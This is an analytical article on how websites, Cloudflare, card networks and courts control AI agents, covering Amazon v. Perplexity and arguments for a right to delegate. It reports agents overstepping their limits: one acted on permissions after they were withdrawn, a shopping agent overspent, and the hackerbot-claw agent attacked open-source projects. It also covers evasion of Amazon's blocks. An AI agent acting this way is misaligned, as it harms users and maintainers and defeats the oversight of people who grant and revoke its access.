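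Anonymous credentials could reach users who have no account with the site. In one scheme Cloudflare described, a user's credential contains a random value and a count of the requests they have left. With each request, the site checks the credential and issues a new one with a lower count. The cryptography keeps the site from linking one request to the next. A site could presumably cut off an abusive user by not issuing the next credential, without learning who they were. Cloudflare prefers this to putting users' identities into signatures, which it considers an unacceptable risk to their privacy. The scheme was still at an early stage in October 2025, and in its basic form only sites behind Cloudflare could accept credentials Cloudflare issued.

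### Finding out in time

A website's operator sees the requests an agent sends to the site, and a card network sees transactions, but neither normally sees what the user asked for or what the agent did elsewhere. If an agent copies someone's private documents into a public forum, the forum receives what looks like an ordinary post.

A clean record is a weaker guide to an AI agent's future behavior than to that of conventional software. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity can't guarantee its behavior. An operator can also run many copies at once, so a fault can do damage in many places before anyone traces it.

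When a gatekeeper withdraws approval, the decision has to reach everyone who relies on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it reaches only some of them. They set up eight servers that checked an agent's permission before letting it change files or a database. Two relays each passed withdrawal notices to four of the servers. The researchers then withdrew the permission but stopped one relay from forwarding the notice. That relay had already confirmed receipt and stored the notice, so the withdrawal looked successful to the sender. Its four servers kept accepting requests, and 112 of the 225 requests sent after the withdrawal were carried out.

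The researchers set the proportion themselves by assigning 112 requests to those four servers, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice. In another experiment, they used an AI agent that chose its own next steps. After its permission was withdrawn, the agent made 145 changes when some servers missed the notice and none when every server received it.

This problem is more likely to affect card networks than Cloudflare. Merchants may be checking agents' signatures against out-of-date copies of the registry, whereas Cloudflare enforces the removal of a bot's Verified status on its own network.

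### Three misbehaving agents

The registered shopping agent described earlier buys running shoes from three shops, for up to $360, when its user wanted one pair for at most $120. This case is about as favourable to the gatekeepers as there could be, because the agent signs its requests and needs both the shops and the card network. Yet each shop sees an ordinary order for one pair, and the bank sees three payments that the user might well have wanted. The user will probably notice first. The bank can then cancel the agent's token to prevent a fourth purchase, but the user still has to return two pairs or dispute the charges. If the agent's software is at fault, the network could protect other users by removing the operator from its registry.

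A limit set in advance would have worked better. Fortune (2026) describes Cloudflare's wallets for agents, which hold stablecoins and have optional guardrails against spending sprees. If the user had put only $120 in such a wallet and the first pair had cost $112, the agent could not have paid for a second.

An agent in the user's own browser is harder to recognise, because its requests come from the user's address and often from accounts the user has logged in to. Cloudflare's November proposals mainly concern agents hosted elsewhere and, Rijo notes, treat local ones separately. The site can block the user's account, which targets the right person but shuts out the customer along with the agent. The user can switch the agent off, and the company that supplies it may be able to disable it for everyone. Amazon tried to keep out Perplexity's Comet browser and eventually went to court.

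Browser makers may play a larger part in future. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are helping to develop PACT, a protocol for managing trust in AI agents, according to Search Engine Journal. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* explains that it involves private tokens, which a site can issue when it already knows the person behind a request through a login or past purchases. The tokens might help sites tell a known customer's agent from a stranger's, but they wouldn't show whether the agent was doing what the customer wanted.

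A self-hosted agent with no known operator may have no approval for a gatekeeper to withdraw. The closest documented case is hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent and attacked open-source projects in early 2026. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper refer to whoever was behind it only as a "threat actor". They counted 16 proposed code changes from the account between 27 February and 2 March, along with comments and bug reports, across six organisations, including their employer, the software company Datadog.

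This agent needed GitHub, but GitHub would have had to act extremely fast to stop it. At Datadog, the agent's first attack ran 17 seconds after it submitted the code, and failed. A second ran 15 seconds after submission, and two minutes later the agent had added a harmless change to the project. Datadog fixed the weakness about 11 hours after the first attempt. The damage was much worse at Trivy, a security scanner. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that 19 minutes after the malicious code ran, someone used a credential stolen in the attack. With it they took over Trivy's repository and deleted years of releases. Closing the hackerbot-claw account would not by itself have cancelled that credential, because the credential belonged to the project.

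The account no longer exists, though Hamsen and colleagues don't say whether GitHub suspended it or its owner deleted it. The campaign is over and the affected projects have fixed their weaknesses, according to Pillar Security, but the agent's instructions are public and thousands of other projects have similar weaknesses. Anyone could run the same attack from a new account. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* links the campaign to a throwaway account that tried the same technique a month earlier, though someone reusing public training material could also explain some of the evidence.

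Datadog suffered little damage because of restrictions it already had in place. The compromised process could not alter the project's main branch or access critical secrets.

The account's disappearance doesn't show whether anyone shut the agent down. The agent claimed to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If it did, Anthropic could have stopped it by cutting off the operator's access to the model, provided Anthropic could identify the customer. The operator could then have switched to an open-weight model on their own computer, which no supplier could cut off.

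## Who is entitled to refuse an agent

Few people would deny that a software project may block an agent that attacks it. Most agents, though, do things their users could do themselves, such as buying shoes, and a company may have no good reason to block them. US law rarely prevents it from doing so. A shop can generally block an agent without permission, and needs a court only for further measures, such as an order that the operator keep its agent off the site. But a legal right to refuse doesn't settle whether a company should have that power over other people's agents, particularly if it sells its own.

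### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, and its built-in agent, the Assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it.

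In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents could do in the store. Amazon could easily have blocked an agent that identified itself, so Perplexity had little reason to comply. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the courts had to decide whose permission counted and who had accessed the computer. In the district court, Judge Maxine Chesney focused on permission. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had permission from its users, but not from Amazon, to enter their accounts. On 9 March 2026 she barred Perplexity's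 Comet agent from Amazon's site and ordered the company to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because it disagreed with the lower court about who had accessed Amazon, concluding that the user had done so with the Assistant's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the decision depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, which the user's browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact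 Amazon's directly. The judges read "access" as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person or company, which excludes a software tool.

MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon had compared Perplexity to someone who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. The comparison fits badly because Comet's users decide what to buy, while a postman has no say in what is sent. The judges also worried that, because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, Amazon's theory might make it a crime to use an agent against a shop's wishes. Civil liberties groups had urged a narrow reading of the law for reasons beyond shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision partly because journalists and researchers also use automated tools to study online platforms.

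The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the agent out, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling gives the most protection to agents that work in the user's own browser, which are also the hardest for a website to recognise. The operator of an agent in a remote browser has less protection, because its own machines, or those of a company it hires, contact the site. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the design that is harder to identify.

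### What Amazon can still do

The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to let Comet in, and its decision does not forbid technical blocking. Amazon used this freedom on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a popup telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, although Amazon evidently recognises it often enough to show users the popup.

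The judges limited their ruling to the two anti-hacking laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether an operator "accesses" a site if its servers contact the site directly, or if its agent acts with more autonomy. Someone who tells an agent to keep the house stocked with food and never checks what it does has a weaker claim to be the one visiting the shop's site than someone who asks for a particular pair of shoes.

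The ruling also left contract claims open, confirming in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The obvious defendant is the customer who accepted the terms, but few shops want to sue their customers, though they can close accounts. Agent operators may also face contract claims. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn and won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction to end the case.

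A site could also sue for trespass to chattels, a tort covering interference with someone's property, including computers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) contrasts two older cases. In 2000 a court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. One shopper's agent is much more like the emails, but a popular platform's agents might together be more like the crawler.

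Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin. If the disputed statement is about how Comet communicates with Amazon, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August ruling depended. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

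In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) considers the Ninth Circuit's decision a clear improvement on Chesney's. Eric Goldman, an internet law professor who added comments to the article, was less sure that the case had an easy answer. He wrote that site operators need a legal power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more of that power than they need. If every site set its own conditions for agents, people could unknowingly break a contract whenever they used one.

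### The case for a right to delegate

The Ninth Circuit decided who was visiting Amazon, and left aside whether people ought to be able to send an agent in the first place. Pattison and colleagues argue that they should. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The user is entitled to use a service, such as a shop where they have an account.
2. Someone who has an entitlement can normally exercise it through a delegate, and the delegate doesn't need an entitlement of its own.
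3. An AI agent is such a delegate, so long as it keeps to what the user authorised and to the limits that bind the user.
4. Blocking the agent therefore blocks the user, so there should be a strong presumption against it.

Platforms can object that the user never had a right to use an agent. If a shop's terms exclude agents, the customer has permission only to shop personally, and can't delegate more than that. Pattison and colleagues answer that an agent is like a browser, and that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone uses. This is an argument about which terms sites should be able to set, and it doesn't establish that customers already have a right to use agents. US law mostly leaves sites free to exclude agents in their terms.

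One argument for delegation is a comparison to medicine, where a surrogate makes decisions for a patient and refusing to deal with the surrogate means overriding the patient. But the patient usually can't act alone, while a shopper whose agent Amazon turns away can still visit the site, though it takes more time. The comparison is stronger for people who would struggle to use the site without help.

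Platforms also stop people from delegating access to other humans, for example by forbidding them to share a password. Pattison and colleagues accept this because the other person might otherwise have paid for access. They argue that an agent is different because it gains nothing for itself and was never a potential customer. That is true of the agent, but its operator may earn subscription fees by offering access to shops it has no agreement with. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity instead compares its agent to an employee or assistant hired by the customer, according to Customer Experience Dive. A restaurant rarely minds if someone's assistant collects their dinner, but it might object if one company supplied assistants to millions of diners and decided which restaurants to suggest.

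Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, defend a similar principle: agents inherit their users' presumption of access and take on equivalent obligations. If a newspaper charges its readers, an agent would have to pay too. This addresses the worry that agents will take for free what people pay for, but the principle is harder to apply to sites that make their money only from people looking at advertisements.

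### Transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues would limit users' freedom to send agents wherever they like. They think agents must identify themselves and the people they act for, although if the user could have visited anonymously, it is enough to prove that someone has authorised the agent. Platforms must disclose which agents they block and why. By this standard, Perplexity was wrong to conceal the Assistant, even if its users had the right to use it.

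An operator that is open about its agent takes a risk, because a site that can recognise an agent can refuse it. Robots.txt files and signatures have so far done little for operators whose agents sites don't want. Pattison and colleagues therefore add a third principle, that platforms may restrict agents only in proportion to concrete risks. A restriction must help with the problem it is meant to solve, there must be no milder measure that would work as well, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

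They accept security as a ground for refusing an agent, along with fraud, safety, server costs and other people's privacy. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps the details in secure storage and can't see them. If Amazon is right, it has a concrete reason to refuse Muse, but not every other company's agent. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns about Comet unconvincing, but it had only a preliminary record.

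Server costs are a real burden, since one user request can lead an agent to open many pages. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Bandara and colleagues propose that sites limit how many requests an agent can make. Where this works, it seems better than blocking agents outright, because it keeps costs down without shutting out customers. A site can still block an agent that ignores the limit.

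Whether a site may block agents to protect its advertising income is a harder question. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent doesn't look at sponsored listings. Pattison and colleagues suggest that protecting this income may not be a legitimate reason to block agents, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But a site can refuse to show its articles to someone using an ad blocker, and many do. A small news site has a much better case than Amazon for refusing agents or charging them, because Amazon would still make money when an agent bought something, while the news site would pay to serve the page and get nothing back. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will make small payments for what they read, but admit they have no complete economic plan.

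A site's right to set terms deserves more weight when its users can go elsewhere and lose little, as they can if a small shop or a support group turns agents away. Pattison and colleagues allow for spaces meant only for people, as an exception that needs a specific justification. When a dominant shop or Cloudflare refuses agents, users have fewer ways round the refusal, and it seems fair to ask for better reasons.

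### Agents that have done harm

These principles protect an agent that has misbehaved much less than they protect agents in general. Delegation covers only what the user authorised and could lawfully do. Hackerbot-claw's operator had no right to break into other people's projects, so could not delegate that right to the agent. The agent also did not disclose whom it was acting for. GitHub could have blocked it under any of the three principles.

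The agent that bought three pairs of running shoes also went beyond its instructions. Under a proportionality principle, a card network could remove the agent's operator from the registry only if the operator's software was at fault, and only until the operator fixed the software.

Pattison and colleagues would let a gatekeeper restrict an agent before it has caused harm if safety tests show a credible way it could do so. They are sceptical of restrictions based only on speculation. That scepticism would rule out blocking all agents because one might someday misbehave. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a new agent with no record and no published tests. A site could reasonably let it browse but ask its user to confirm each purchase, which would limit the harm without excluding the agent.

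The mildest effective measure depends on the tools a site has. If one agent keeps filling the baskets of a small shop that has only Cloudflare's free controls, the shop's mildest option may be to block every agent. Cloudflare is more responsible for that overreach than the shop, because it could offer finer controls.

The operator of a website under attack has to act within seconds, before it can weigh the costs and benefits of a block. Any serious assessment of whether the block was proportionate would have to come afterwards, in an appeal or a review by someone other than the company that imposed it.

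### Gatekeepers with interests of their own

Cloudflare sells website owners protection from unwanted agents, and sells developers the hosting, remote browsers and wallets that agents use. It also decides which agents deserve Verified status, so a company that rents out remote browsers may need a competitor's approval. Cloudflare did include two such competitors, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, among its first signed agents. But an operator that lost its status could reasonably wonder whether Cloudflare had considered anything besides its conduct.

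Cloudflare can tell critics of its power over agents' status that site owners make the final decision, and that its proposed registry format would let them rely on other people's lists. Both answers are fair, but they depend on owners making the effort to choose for themselves. A small shop is unlikely to compare several registries and will probably keep whatever Cloudflare recommends.

Amazon has a more direct conflict of interest. It runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025 it changed its robots.txt file to restrict AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. This doesn't prove that Amazon blocks rivals to protect Rufus, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy,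 has said the company is talking to possible partners. But if third-party agents must respect a shop's decision not to take part, as Amazon insists, then Buy For Me must do so too.

In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks without a court order, after it began publishing US diplomatic cables. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a local card processor had broken its contract by cutting off the company collecting the donations. A contract could therefore give the operator of a blocked agent some recourse, but the ruling came more than two years after the networks acted, and a business that depends on card payments might not survive that long.

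Cloudflare's decision to block Kiwi Farms in September 2022 is easier to defend. The forum's users had organised harassment campaigns, and Cloudflare cited an immediate threat to human life. Only days earlier, the company had argued publicly against withdrawing security services from sites because of their content. The case for acting quickly was strong, but the reversal shows how little customers may learn from a company's stated policy about what it will do under pressure. The forum later returned with help from other suppliers.

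### Possible limits in law

US regulators have only narrow powers over a company's decision to refuse an agent. Pattison and colleagues doubt that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could create a general right of access for agents. The FTC might act against a platform that advertised unrestricted access while secretly blocking or slowing its customers' agents, because that could mislead people about what they were paying for. Antitrust law offers less basis for intervening, since US courts generally don't require a company to help its competitors.

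Legislation could go further. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The name suggests that it would require gatekeepers to deal with agents without discrimination. The draft is not binding because it was released for comment before being formally introduced as a bill.

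Pattison and colleagues describe their work as very close to Warner's draft. They would start with common standards that let platforms and agents recognise each other, and a requirement that platforms disclose their restrictions. They would also consider limits on blanket blocking that pushes users towards a platform's own agent. Under these rules, a gatekeeper could still refuse an agent that had committed fraud or overloaded a server, but would have to do so openly.
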